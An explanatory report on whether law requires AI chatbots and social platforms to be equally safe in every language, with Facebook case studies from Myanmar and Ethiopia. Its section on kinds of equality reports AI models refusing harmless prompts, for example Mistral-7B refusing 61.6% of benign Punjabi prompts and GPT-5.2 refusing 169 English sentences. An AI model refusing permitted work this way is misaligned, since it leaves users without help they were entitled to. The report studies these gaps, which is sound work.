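# Do the rules require AI products to be equally safe in every language they serve?

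## What equal safety across languages means, and the kinds of rule that could require it

Safety parity means that a product protects its users from harm comparably well, whatever language they use. It matters for chatbots and social media platforms because companies offer both in dozens of languages but often build and test the safeguards mainly in English. A safeguard is anything that limits harm from a product, such as a refusal trained into a model, a filter, a human moderator, a channel for reporting abuse, or a warning. Lawmakers have written much more about the safety of these products than about language, so it takes some work to find out whether the rules require parity.

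Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes tests that the group, whose linguists work with refugees and asylum seekers, ran in 2025 with the nonprofit Taraaz. In one case, the testers described a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. In every run outside English, the chatbots offered a list of herbal remedies. In English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to give the list, pointed out how serious the symptoms were and advised professional care. It never refused in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish. The safeguard was unreliable even in English, but it gave English speakers a chance of a warning that Pashto speakers did not have in these tests. The case comes from Taraaz's dataset *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), which contains 655 such comparisons between English and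 four other languages, across three models.

### Where safeguards sit, and why language weakens them

Developers first train the model on dangerous requests paired with the answers they want, until it declines similar new requests. How well this works in a given language depends partly on how much text in that language the model was trained on. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) puts the English share of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, at about 42.6% and the Swahili share at 0.01%, although more than 100 million people speak Swahili. Developers also rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a handful of well-resourced languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, an industry brief on weapons and hacking risks. They rely on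 refusals learned in English carrying over to languages such as Swahili. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes that this transfer is not reliable.

Many providers put filters around the model. A filter is usually a classifier, an automated system that sorts content, for example into harmful and harmless. It can check both the user's message and the model's answer, and it can err by missing harm or by flagging something innocent. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested filters on *AfriGuard*, a set of prompts in ten African languages. Meta's Llama Guard models tended to miss harm, while several others flagged too much.

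Some newer filters apply a safety policy written in ordinary prose, so the language of the policy matters too. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an experiment from the software company Mozilla.ai, a filter called Glider scored the same chatbot answers against an English policy and against the same policy in Farsi. The two scores differed by two points or more on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which chatbot had produced the answers. Mozilla.ai did not repeat the test, so some of that difference may be noise. Another filter, FlowJudge, hardly changed its scores, but it was lenient with nearly every answer.

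AI products also need human moderators to review what the filters flag and what users report. A company with two Oromo speakers on its staff cannot cover nights and weekends in Oromo, however good their judgement. Reporting and appeals depend on the same few people. A complaint form in English is little use to someone who reads only Oromo, and a translated form is not much better if nobody who reads Oromo opens the complaint. A smaller problem is that users who cannot read the terms of use, which set out what the company forbids, do not know which rule to invoke.

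Companies can fix only the weaknesses they find, and many tests in other languages are translated from English, so they can miss local problems. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health test translated from English for use in India. The test may contain nothing on tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a model could pass without being tested on the questions that Indian users ask.

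Some safety failures are harder to detect because they depend on local context. Respond Crisis Translation's linguists saw a chatbot advise a political refugee, in Farsi, to contact the Iranian embassy. A generic filter would probably not block this advice, which is sound for most travellers but could expose this refugee to arrest. Local context also matters when users are in distress. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety test for emotional-support chatbots, treats Mexican Spanish separately because its speakers have different crisis services, idioms and indirect ways of saying that they are in trouble.

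### Four kinds of equality

"Equally safe" in every language can mean any of four things, and a product can meet one without meeting the others.

They may want equal quality, meaning answers that are as fluent, accurate and useful in Hausa as in English. Even in a strong model, the gap between languages can be larger for quality than for safety. In tests by Azime and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 for its handling of risk in African languages and 98.8 on the same prompts in English. For the quality of its language, it scored 86.2 in African languages and 99.0 in English. Another OpenAI model did the grading, which may have inflated its scores. A regulator who looked only at the safety scores would find little to object to, and might miss language problems that matter to a Hausa speaker trying to follow instructions about a medicine.

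A second demand is equal refusal of harmful requests, which is the focus of most safety research. Refusal is easy to mismeasure, because a weak model that receives a dangerous request in Igbo may produce garbled text, and a tester who counts only harmful answers will record a success. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and found it often. This kind of safety is likely to disappear as the model's Igbo improves. Models are also not always safer in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations (models at particular settings) in ten languages, and 22 of them failed most often in English. The researchers checked the Grok models, where this pattern was clearest, and found that garbled answers explained very little of it.

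Over-blocking means refusing or removing harmless content by mistake, and here too English speakers can be worse off. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng asked GPT-5.2 to complete the same 4,900 sentences about social groups in English and Swahili. It refused 169 in English and none in Swahili. The researchers count all of these as false refusals, though some of the sentences invite a stereotype and a cautious developer might defend declining them. Speakers of other languages can also be the ones worse off. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test for South Asian languages, one small older model, Mistral-7B, refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Refusal counts also miss some failures to help. In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers African languages, models refused many harmless prompts in English as well, but a larger share of their answers in the African languages missed the point or made no sense.

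The last demand is for equal access to complaint processes and help when something goes wrong, such as a form for contesting a deleted post or the number of a crisis line. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, put three mental-health questions, one of them about crisis resources for suicidal thoughts, to three free products in seven languages. ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers had no source at all. Perplexity, an AI search product, averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language. These figures pool the three questions, and the number of links is a rough measure of help. But they show that the gap is partly due to product design, since Perplexity's engineers faced the same shortage of Twi web pages as ChatGPT's.

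Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the herbal-remedy case, shows how much the four can differ. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng also gave it their 4,900 sentences, and it refused none in either language, so it was exactly equal on over-blocking. Yet it withheld the herbal remedies only in English. The comparison is loose because only one of the tests used Swahili, but the first result gave no reason to expect the second.

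The demands can also conflict. Making a filter stricter in Hausa will catch more harm, but it will probably also block more harmless messages, closing one gap and opening another. Parity also doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so a company could reach it by making the English version less safe. Anyone drafting a parity rule would therefore want to include a minimum standard.

### Three kinds of duty

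Lawmakers can approach the matter through the result, the procedure or the published record.

An outcome duty is a legal duty to reach a stated result. For example, a hypothetical rule could require a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests at the same rate, within two percentage points, in every language its provider serves.

A process duty requires a company to assess and reduce risks without requiring a particular result. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's main law on online platforms, imposes one. Article 34, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their services, and the assessment "shall take into account specific regional or linguistic aspects".

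A disclosure duty is a duty to publish facts, such as the number of human moderators a platform employs for each language.

Only an outcome duty could require parity in the strict sense. It is also the hardest to write, because somebody has to choose among the four kinds of equality, pick a test and set a margin, and it is hard to enforce. Under a process duty, a company that discovers a gap between German and Maltese, records it and adopts a reasonable plan to narrow it may have complied even though the gap remains. The duty's effectiveness depends on whether a regulator can reject a weak plan. A disclosure duty protects nobody directly, but a published figure of zero Maltese-speaking moderators gives journalists, researchers and regulators a starting point for investigation. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish the results of their multilingual tests for much the same reason.

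Companies can promise any of these things without being legally required to. In the New Delhi commitments of February 2026, AI companies promised to evaluate their models in more languages. This promise resembles a process duty, but it is not binding.

### Which languages does a product serve?

Each of these duties needs a list of languages. For a social network the list is fairly easy to draw up, because the company has chosen which languages to put in its menus. It is harder for a chatbot, whose developers may never have decided that it should work in Twi. Its training data included some Twi, so it will answer anyone who writes to it in Twi, though imperfectly.

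A served language is one in which a provider offers, advertises or knowingly supports its product, not just one in which the model can answer. "Knowingly" is the hardest part of this definition to apply. Suppose a company has no Twi menu and buys no advertising in Ghana, but its own records show that 200,000 people a week write to its chatbot in Twi. It would be strange to let the company claim ignorance. A rule based only on menus and advertising would allow that, and would reward companies for staying quiet about the languages their products handle. If a rule instead covered every language the model can answer in, the cheapest way to comply might be to block Twi, leaving its speakers with no product instead of a poorly protected one.

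Nobody can test every language. People speak more than 7,000, and by the Frontier Model Forum's count most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20. The Forum suggests full testing in priority languages, basic testing in a further group, and a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages. It would test for deliberate attacks in a wider range of languages, because an attacker can pick any language in which the safeguards are weak, including one that hardly any ordinary customer uses. Requiring safety only in the languages a product serves therefore works fairly well for protecting users but rather badly for protecting everyone else.

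A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled examples for training and testing, however many people speak it. Quechua, for example, has millions of speakers and still counts as low-resource. Researchers do not agree on the definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term and found definitions based on money and politics, on people and equipment, on data and software, or on how much say a community has in what others build for it. AI products may still serve a low-resource language. Maltese has little text online, but it is an official language of the EU, and a company that offers its product in Maltese is serving that language.

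The question is whether the EU AI Act, the Digital Services Act, any national law or the companies' own commitments require comparable safeguards in each language served. For any that do, the question is also which kind of equality they protect and which kind of duty they create to protect it.

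## Myanmar, 2013 to 2018: few Burmese-speaking moderators and a late response

Facebook's record in Myanmar is perhaps the clearest case of a company serving users in a language that it could hardly moderate. In 2014 it had one reviewer who could read Burmese, the main language of a country of about 50 million people. In 2017 the army drove some 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from the western state of Rakhine, out of the country. By then, Facebook users had spent years calling for the Rohingya to be expelled or killed, mostly in Burmese and against the site's rules.

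### Growth and early warnings

Only 1.1% of Myanmar's population used the internet in 2012, according to Steve Stecklow's Reuters investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). In 2013 the government opened the phone market to two foreign companies, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Phone companies then let customers use Facebook without paying for data, and it became the only site many people used.

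Burmese was a language Facebook served from early on, because the company knew that people posted in it. But the menus were in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak.

The warnings to Facebook began in November 2013, when the Australian filmmaker Aela Callan, who was studying hate speech from the previous year's riots, met one of the company's vice presidents in California. Callan was introduced to Internet.org, Facebook's project to bring poorer countries online, and to staff who worked with civil society groups, but to nobody "who could deal with the actual problem". In 2014 the researcher Matt Schissler sent the company examples of hate speech, including a page whose title promised to "genocide all of the Muslims". Facebook took that page down.

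In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. The government briefly blocked Facebook and asked a consultant, Chris Tun, to contact the company. Facebook agreed to look at reports sent by email, but Tun found that officials had to translate the posts into English first. In 2015 Schissler and David Madden, the founder of a Yangon technology hub called Phandeeyar, each gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters on how people were using the site against Muslims.

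Facebook did hire, slowly. The table gives the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers beside the number of users.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | no figure | |
| Early 2015 | 2 | no figure | |
| Later in 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | about 300,000 |

Reuters pieced the staff figures together from internal messages and former workers, because Facebook did not publish them. The June 2018 figure covers only the main team, which the contractor Accenture ran in Kuala Lumpur. Facebook had three more Burmese speakers in Dublin in April 2018, and no employees in Myanmar.

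The ratios are crude because most users never post anything hateful. But four people working 40 hours a week cannot keep even one moderator on duty at all times.

### How a post in Burmese escaped removal

Facebook relied heavily on users to report hateful posts, but the reporting form was in English until the company introduced a Burmese interface with the help of volunteer translators. People who could read the form also had trouble using it. Activists reported a photograph of an aid worker in a post that called him a traitor to the nation, and Facebook replied that the photograph broke no rule. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activists had reported the photograph and not the comment above it.

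A report then went to a reviewer who may not have been able to read the post. Before Accenture hired its first Burmese speakers in Manila in 2015, English speakers at the outsourced operation there handled posts from Myanmar. One former worker told Reuters that in hate speech cases the team would answer "I don't know the language" and leave the matter to Facebook. Former reviewers who covered Southeast Asia also said they handled 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes with a few seconds for each, though Facebook denied setting quotas. They said they were trained to leave a post up if in doubt.

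Software might have found posts that nobody reported, but Burmese text was unusually hard for it to process. A Facebook official blamed the way fonts display Burmese on screen, which was probably a loose description of a conflict between two text encodings, Unicode and Zawgyi.

Computers store each character as a number, and Unicode is the international standard for which number stands for which character. Most phones in Myanmar instead used Zawgyi, a font that assigned many of Unicode's Burmese numbers to other shapes. The two also store some characters in a different order. One common Burmese vowel sign is written to the left of its consonant but pronounced after it. Unicode stores the consonant first and the software draws the vowel on the left, whereas Zawgyi stores the vowel first, as it appears on the page. Zawgyi users can also type some words in several ways that look identical on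 screen but are stored as different strings of numbers.

A filter that searches for a slur in Unicode will miss the same slur written in Zawgyi. A classifier that learns from examples has a similar problem, because the same word appears in its training data as several unrelated strings, and Burmese examples were already scarce. Engineers can work around this by guessing which encoding a post uses and converting everything to Unicode first. The guess is least reliable for very short texts, such as a threat of a few words in a comment thread.

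Machine translation might have let English speakers help with moderation, but Facebook's was very poor. Reuters tried it on a post from August 2017 that began "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar" ("kalar" is a slur for Muslims). Facebook translated this as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." An English-speaking reviewer with only this translation would have seen nothing to remove. Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the example is little evidence of how well that system worked.

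### The violence of 2017 and Facebook's response

In August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked police stations in Rakhine, and the army responded with what UN officials described as a campaign of killing, mass rape and arson. Myanmar's government denied the allegations. As the violence peaked, one user posted a news article from an army-controlled publication and wrote of the Rohingya, "We need to destroy their race." Reuters found the post still up eleven months later.

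In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Vox that the company's systems had caught inflammatory messages in Myanmar the previous September. Phandeeyar and five other local groups replied in an open letter: "We believe your system, in this case, was us." Zuckerberg apologised, and in April he told US senators that Facebook was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers. In August, Reuters and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims, some of which had been up for six years. Facebook removed the items Reuters pointed out and agreed that all of them had broken its rules.

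Mia Garlick, Facebook's policy director for the region, told Reuters, "We were too slow to respond". The company made a fuller admission in November 2018, when Alex Warofka (2018) wrote on its behalf in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the site to incite violence offline.

By then Facebook had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers. In August it had removed 18 accounts and 52 pages, including the page of the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and it removed more in October. Facebook (2018) said it was preserving the data from these accounts for investigators. It also said it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 and had found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017.

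That is a large improvement in nine months, and it suggests that the technical problems were less of a barrier than the years of inaction might imply. But the percentage is a share of the posts that Facebook acted on, so it doesn't measure how many hateful posts the company missed, and no outsider could check the figure.

### What the inquiries found

The UN Human Rights Council set up a Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar in 2017. The government refused to let its investigators in, so they relied on 875 interviews with victims and witnesses, along with satellite images, documents and social media posts. In their 2018 report, they called Facebook's response to hate speech slow and ineffective. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) says the Mission judged Facebook's role in the violence "significant". The Mission did not estimate how much of the violence the posts had caused, and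 Amnesty International quotes it as saying that this question "must be independently and thoroughly examined".

Facebook commissioned and paid for its own study by BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, which kept control of the text. BSR conducted its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from May to September of that year, using the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard for companies, as its method. It concluded that Facebook had done too little before 2018 but was now taking the right steps. In a summary, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), BSR also emphasized that people in the country were still learning to judge what they read online, that the rule of law was weak, and that a minority of users were trying to incite violence.

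News outlets treated the assessment as a confession. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, said the document did not support that reading and called it "anodyne". The criticism seems fair with regard to causes. If the trouble lies with a few bad users and an inexperienced public, the natural remedy is more moderators and some public education, and there is little reason to change the product's design.

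In 2022, Amnesty International examined Facebook's design, drawing on interviews with Rohingya refugees and internal company papers, leaked by a former employee, that also bear on the later Ethiopian case. *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (PBS News, 2022) reports that the company had for years described Facebook as a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that it had failed to moderate adequately. Amnesty International argued that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified and promoted" content inciting violence against the Rohingya. The leaked papers are good evidence that staff knew the ranking system could spread harmful posts, but weaker evidence of what it did in Myanmar in 2017, because much of the research in them concerned other countries.

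### How much of the failure language explains

Better coverage of Burmese, by people or software able to read it, would have dealt with much of what Reuters found. The posts broke rules Facebook already had, and the company removed them once somebody pointed them out.

Language does not explain why Facebook had so few Burmese-speaking moderators. Callan, Schissler and Madden warned the company in English, at its headquarters. Facebook made $15.9 billion in profit in 2017, and in 2018 it found dozens of Burmese speakers within months.

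Reviewers fluent in Burmese would not have solved the problem of ranking either. Facebook gives more prominence to posts that draw more reactions. Two Rohingya women who sued the company argue that this rewarded hatred. The court hearing their appeal illustrated the argument with two imaginary posts, a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya plot against Buddhists. In the court's example, the false story draws furious comments and so reaches more people, who also comment, and its author learns to write more posts like it.

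The court noted that the algorithm may have been the same everywhere. If so, it could still have harmed Burmese speakers more than English speakers, because Myanmar was closer to mass violence and less of the content it promoted was taken down. A post that stays up for months keeps collecting reactions, so slow moderation probably made the ranking problem worse. None of the inquiries quantified either effect.

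Even a good Burmese-speaking team might have left up some of the most damaging material. Madden showed Facebook staff a doctored picture of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's Buddhist leader, in a Muslim headscarf. In Myanmar the picture was a smear implying that she sided with Muslims. It contained no slur or threat, so a reviewer who understood the smear might still have found no rule against it.

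In October 2018 *The New York Times* reported that hundreds of Myanmar military personnel had spent years running Facebook pages that appeared to be about pop stars and other harmless subjects, and had used them to spread propaganda against the Rohingya. Reviewers who judge one post at a time would struggle to catch this, whatever languages they read, because it requires investigating who is behind the accounts.

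Twitter offers a partial test of whether language explains the late response, because some of the hostile posts there were in English. In the last days of August 2017, more than 1,200 new accounts began following one human rights campaigner, Matthew Smith. The analytics firm Mentionmapp examined 564 of them for Reuters and classed 62% as anti-Rohingya. It thought people rather than bots had run the campaign, but could not say who had organised it. A year later Reuters still found tweets in English calling the Rohingya illegal immigrants and land robbers. Twitter almost certainly had moderators who read English, although some of these tweets were less clearly against its rules than the worst Burmese posts were.

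Moderation staffing can also shrink again. Ashley Kinseth's commentary *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (New Mandala, 2026) describes a surge of anti-Rohingya hate in the Southeast Asian countries where refugees now live, while companies have reduced moderation.

### The law then, and the lawsuits since

No Myanmar or US law at the time required Facebook to moderate Burmese as well as English, or to publish how many Burmese speakers it employed. When Reuters asked for the worldwide number, an official said it was "impossible to know, to be definitive on that". The EU's Digital Services Act later required the largest platforms to report such figures, but only for the EU's official languages.

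The Rohingya women sued in California in 2021 on behalf of a wider class of refugees and asked for at least $150 billion. They argued that Facebook was a defective product and that the company, by then called Meta, had been negligent. One defect they listed was that users could post in Burmese but report posts only in English. The trial court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed the two-year filing deadline.

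On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of what its users post. Judges Nelson and Berzon (2026), in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, agreed that Meta was immune because the circuit's earlier decisions treat recommending posts as publishing, but both wrote separately that those decisions had stretched the law too far. The court did not rule on whether Facebook had helped to cause the violence.

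The plaintiffs had asked the court to apply Myanmar's law, which has no equivalent immunity. But their expert could not find any case in Myanmar about a social media company. The Telecommunications Act of 2013 makes it an offence to threaten or bully people over a network, and to abet this, but does not mention a platform's liability for what it publishes. The judges accepted that Myanmar had an interest in protecting its people, but held that its law reflected too little of that interest.

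International courts did not provide an alternative. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, so the defendant in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* is Myanmar, not Meta. Judgment in that case was due on 19 November 2026, according to Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026).

In May 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before eleven of the Ninth Circuit's judges (MediaPost, *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*). Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Another panel of the court was still citing the April ruling on 3 November, which suggests that the full court had not reopened the case. The appeal judges also left in place the finding that the plaintiffs sued too late, as the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Panel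 Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, so even a win on Section 230 might not revive the case.

The complaint about English-only reporting might have fared better than the Rohingya plaintiffs' other claims. In a 2025 case against Twitter, the Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 does not necessarily protect a company from a claim that its reporting tools are defective, because the company can improve them without having to monitor what users post. But the Rohingya plaintiffs mentioned the English form only once in their opening brief and did not defend the point in their reply, so the judges treated it as forfeited.

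The November panel used the same reasoning in the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) to revive a trafficking victim's claim that Instagram, which Meta also owns, had no adequate way to report sex trafficking. It said the Rohingya ruling was no obstacle because of the forfeiture. The decision does not bind later panels, and it settles only that Meta is not immune from the claim. But it leaves room to argue in the Ninth Circuit that a reporting form users cannot read is a product defect. A plaintiff would still have to sue in time, show that the company owed them a usable form, and prove that its absence caused their injury.

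## Ethiopia, 2019 to 2026: missing language tools, leaked documents and a lawsuit

Facebook's next severe test after Myanmar came in Ethiopia, Africa's second most populous country. In November 2020 war broke out between the federal government and forces from the northern Tigray region. The war had killed an estimated 600,000 people by the end of 2022, according to *A $1.6 billion lawsuit alleges Facebook's inaction fueled violence in Ethiopia* (Olson, 2022), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. Facebook had less excuse for being unprepared this time. It had apologised for Myanmar in 2018, opened a moderation hub for East Africa in Nairobi in 2019, and came to list Ethiopia among the countries at the highest risk of conflict. Yet in 2020 it still had no software to find hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages.

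### Several languages and an early warning

Most of the trouble in Myanmar was in one language, but Ethiopians speak about 85. Amharic has long been the working language of the federal government. Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, is related to Amharic and uses the same script. Oromo, which has the most native speakers, is a much more distant relative and uses the Latin alphabet. A word filter built for Amharic is useless for Oromo, and a moderator who reads one may not read the other.

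According to Meta, fewer than 10% of Ethiopians used Facebook, but its influence extended well beyond its users. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, cites experts who said in briefings that Ethiopian media hardly covered the areas at war, so people turned to Facebook for news. A rumour posted there could also endanger people who had never opened an account.

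Facebook had warnings before the war. In December 2019 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to give Ethiopian civil society groups a fast way to report dangerous posts. In June 2020 gunmen killed Hachalu Hundessa, a singer who had championed the Oromo, and at least 150 people died in riots that hate speech on Facebook helped to spread. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Facebook translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo only after this violence, and did not designate Ethiopia an "at risk country" until 2021, after the war had begun.

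### What the leaked documents revealed

Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's preparations comes from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to US regulators and Congress in 2021. That October, she told senators that the company was fuelling ethnic violence in Ethiopia.

According to one of the documents, Facebook had no classifier in 2020 for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, and none for misinformation in Burmese, two years after its apology. Reuters described the document in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally*, carried by the Lincoln Daily News. Languages with few moderators tend to lack classifiers too, because engineers train classifiers on posts that people have marked as harmful or harmless, and many of those marks come from moderators' everyday decisions.

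The documents also described how Facebook sorted countries into tiers, using criteria that were not public. Platformer's *The tier list* reported that the United States and some other countries received translated rules, classifiers in their languages and teams that watched around the clock for viral hoaxes and incitement. Ethiopia, despite its high place on a list of dangerous countries, lacked some of the most basic of these, including rules in all its official languages.

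*The New York Times* reported in October 2021 that, according to one document, Facebook allotted 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, although North Americans made up about 10% of its daily users. That works out at roughly 60 times as much per user. Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked abroad. The budget also covered misinformation but not hate speech, and it was divided by country rather than language, so it doesn't directly show what Facebook spent on Amharic. The figures are good evidence of Facebook's priorities, but they don't measure how much less protection Amharic speakers had.

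Some of the failures in the documents had causes other than language. According to JURIST's *African newspaper 'The Continent' reports Facebook failed to contain hate speech* (2021), *The Continent* obtained the documents and found that employees knew of a disinformation network aligned with the Fano, an Amhara militia, so someone at the company had understood enough to identify it. Gathimba cites an internal paper from April 2020 and argues that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts because removal would have hurt its measure of user engagement. If that is right, more Amharic-speaking staff would have found more hateful posts, but Facebook might not have taken them down.

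Facebook replied that it had since improved. In a CNN report that the California station KION appears to have carried, a spokesperson said the company had spent two years adding local staff and review capacity, and now covered Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. The company did not say how many people reviewed each language. Facebook also announced that it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of content in Ethiopia for hate speech between May and October 2021, about 98% of which it had detected before any user complained.

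Those numbers suggest that Facebook built working detection within about a year once it decided to. But the 98%, like the equivalent percentage for Myanmar, doesn't count content the company missed. It also implies that user reports led to the removal of only about 1,800 pieces of content in six months, in a country at war. Either the software was finding nearly everything, or reporting a post rarely got it removed. During the same months, Reuters found Amharic posts that called ethnic groups the enemy and threatened them with death. The Mail & Guardian's *Facebook fails to curb the spread of hate speech in Ethiopia* (2021) describes one from 30 August, in which a user called the Qimant, a small minority in the Amhara region, "snitches" and singled out those in the town of Aykel.

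### Fourteen advertisements

Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates abuses by companies, found a way to test the system from outside. Facebook reviews advertisements before publishing them, so a tester can submit one, check whether the company accepts it, and withdraw it before anybody sees it. The group had already done this in Burmese. It chose Amharic next, arguing that after Myanmar, Facebook ought to be best at analysing these languages.

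In 2022 Global Witness submitted 12 text advertisements in Amharic to Facebook. All used dehumanising language to call for the murder of Amhara, Oromo or Tigrayan people, and Facebook approved all 12, according to an Associated Press report on PBS. Global Witness then told Meta, which agreed that it should have rejected them and described its work on Amharic. A week later the group submitted two more, again using real examples of hate speech, and Facebook approved both.

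The system missed all fourteen advertisements, which is informative even for a small sample. If it had caught even one in five such advertisements, the chance of all fourteen getting through would have been under 5%. This assumes that the examples were typical, but Global Witness picked them because they were blatant, which should have made them easier to catch. A bigger reservation is that advertisements go through somewhat different checks from ordinary posts. Meta replied that machines and people can make mistakes.

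The Ethiopian test had no English comparison, so it could not show whether Amharic speakers were less protected than English speakers or whether the system was bad in general. A third test, in Kenya, included both English and Swahili. Global Witness and Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit, submitted 20 advertisements that referred to rape and beheadings, half in each language. Facebook accepted the Swahili ones immediately, according to WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech*. It initially rejected some of the English ones, but only for profanity and bad grammar, and approved them after the testers fixed those problems. In the end, English and Swahili speakers in Kenya were equally unprotected, which would not have violated a rule that required parity but set no minimum standard.

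### When moderators can read the post

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts, funded by Meta, that reviews the company's decisions on individual posts. Meta must follow the board's rulings on those posts but can decline its wider recommendations. Two of the board's Ethiopian cases involved posts that Amharic-speaking moderators had read and understood.

The first, which the Board decided in December 2021, concerned an Amharic post claiming that Tigrayan forces had killed and raped civilians in the area of Raya Kobo with the help of local Tigrayans. Facebook's software flagged it, and two Amharic-speaking moderators in turn judged it should come down. When the Board took up the case, Meta decided its moderators had been wrong and restored the post. The Board sided with the moderators, holding that an unverified claim made during a war, accusing an ethnic group of complicity in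 atrocities, could lead to violence.

The second case, decided in October 2022, involved the opposite mistake. The Tigray regional government's communications office had posted a message in Amharic urging federal soldiers to turn their weapons on the prime minister's side and warning that those who refused would die. Two Amharic-speaking moderators left it up. A specialist team Meta had set up for the Ethiopian crisis removed it two days later, after more than 300,000 views, and the Board upheld the removal. In both cases moderators needed to know Amharic, but they also needed time and clear instructions to judge what a post might lead to.

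In 2021, after a case involving a Burmese post, the Board asked Meta to make its internal guidance for moderators available in the languages they review. Meta declined, preferring a single English version. The Board had more success with the public rules. After a case about a Punjabi post, it asked Meta to translate them into Punjabi and urged it to offer them in every language its users widely speak. In the Raya Kobo decision, the Board asked for an independent assessment of how people had used Facebook to spread hatred in Ethiopia, including whether Meta's language capabilities were adequate. Meta agreed only to consider whether such a study was feasible.

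### Too much removal in Arabic, too little in Hebrew

Another of the Board's requests did lead to a study, which found that weak language coverage can silence people as well as expose them to harm. In September 2021 the Board asked for an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, the consultancy that had assessed its role in Myanmar, to examine its moderation during the May 2021 fighting between Israel and Palestinian armed groups. BSR published its findings in September 2022.

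It concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, and had missed more harmful content in Hebrew. One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so its software searched for hostile Arabic posts, while Meta relied on people to report Hebrew ones. As a result, Hebrew speakers could post more freely, and the targets of hateful Hebrew posts had less protection.

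The Arabic classifier was also error-prone. Arabic varies so much between countries that a Moroccan and a Palestinian can struggle to follow each other's everyday speech, and Meta often sent Palestinian posts to moderators who did not know the dialect. The classifier probably then learned to repeat their mistakes because it was trained on their decisions. In one case, a contractor added the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, to a list of blocked terms. The contractor had taken the term from a US government list that included an armed group with a similar name. For a time, people searching for news of clashes at the mosque could not find posts under the hashtag.

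BSR called the bias unintentional and attributed it only partly to language. Meta's rules on dangerous organisations follow American terrorism lists, which include many Palestinian groups, so even a perfect Arabic team applying those rules would have removed more content from Palestinians. Meta paid for the study, which if anything makes the study's criticisms of the company more credible. Readers cannot check the size of the gap because BSR did not publish the underlying error rates.

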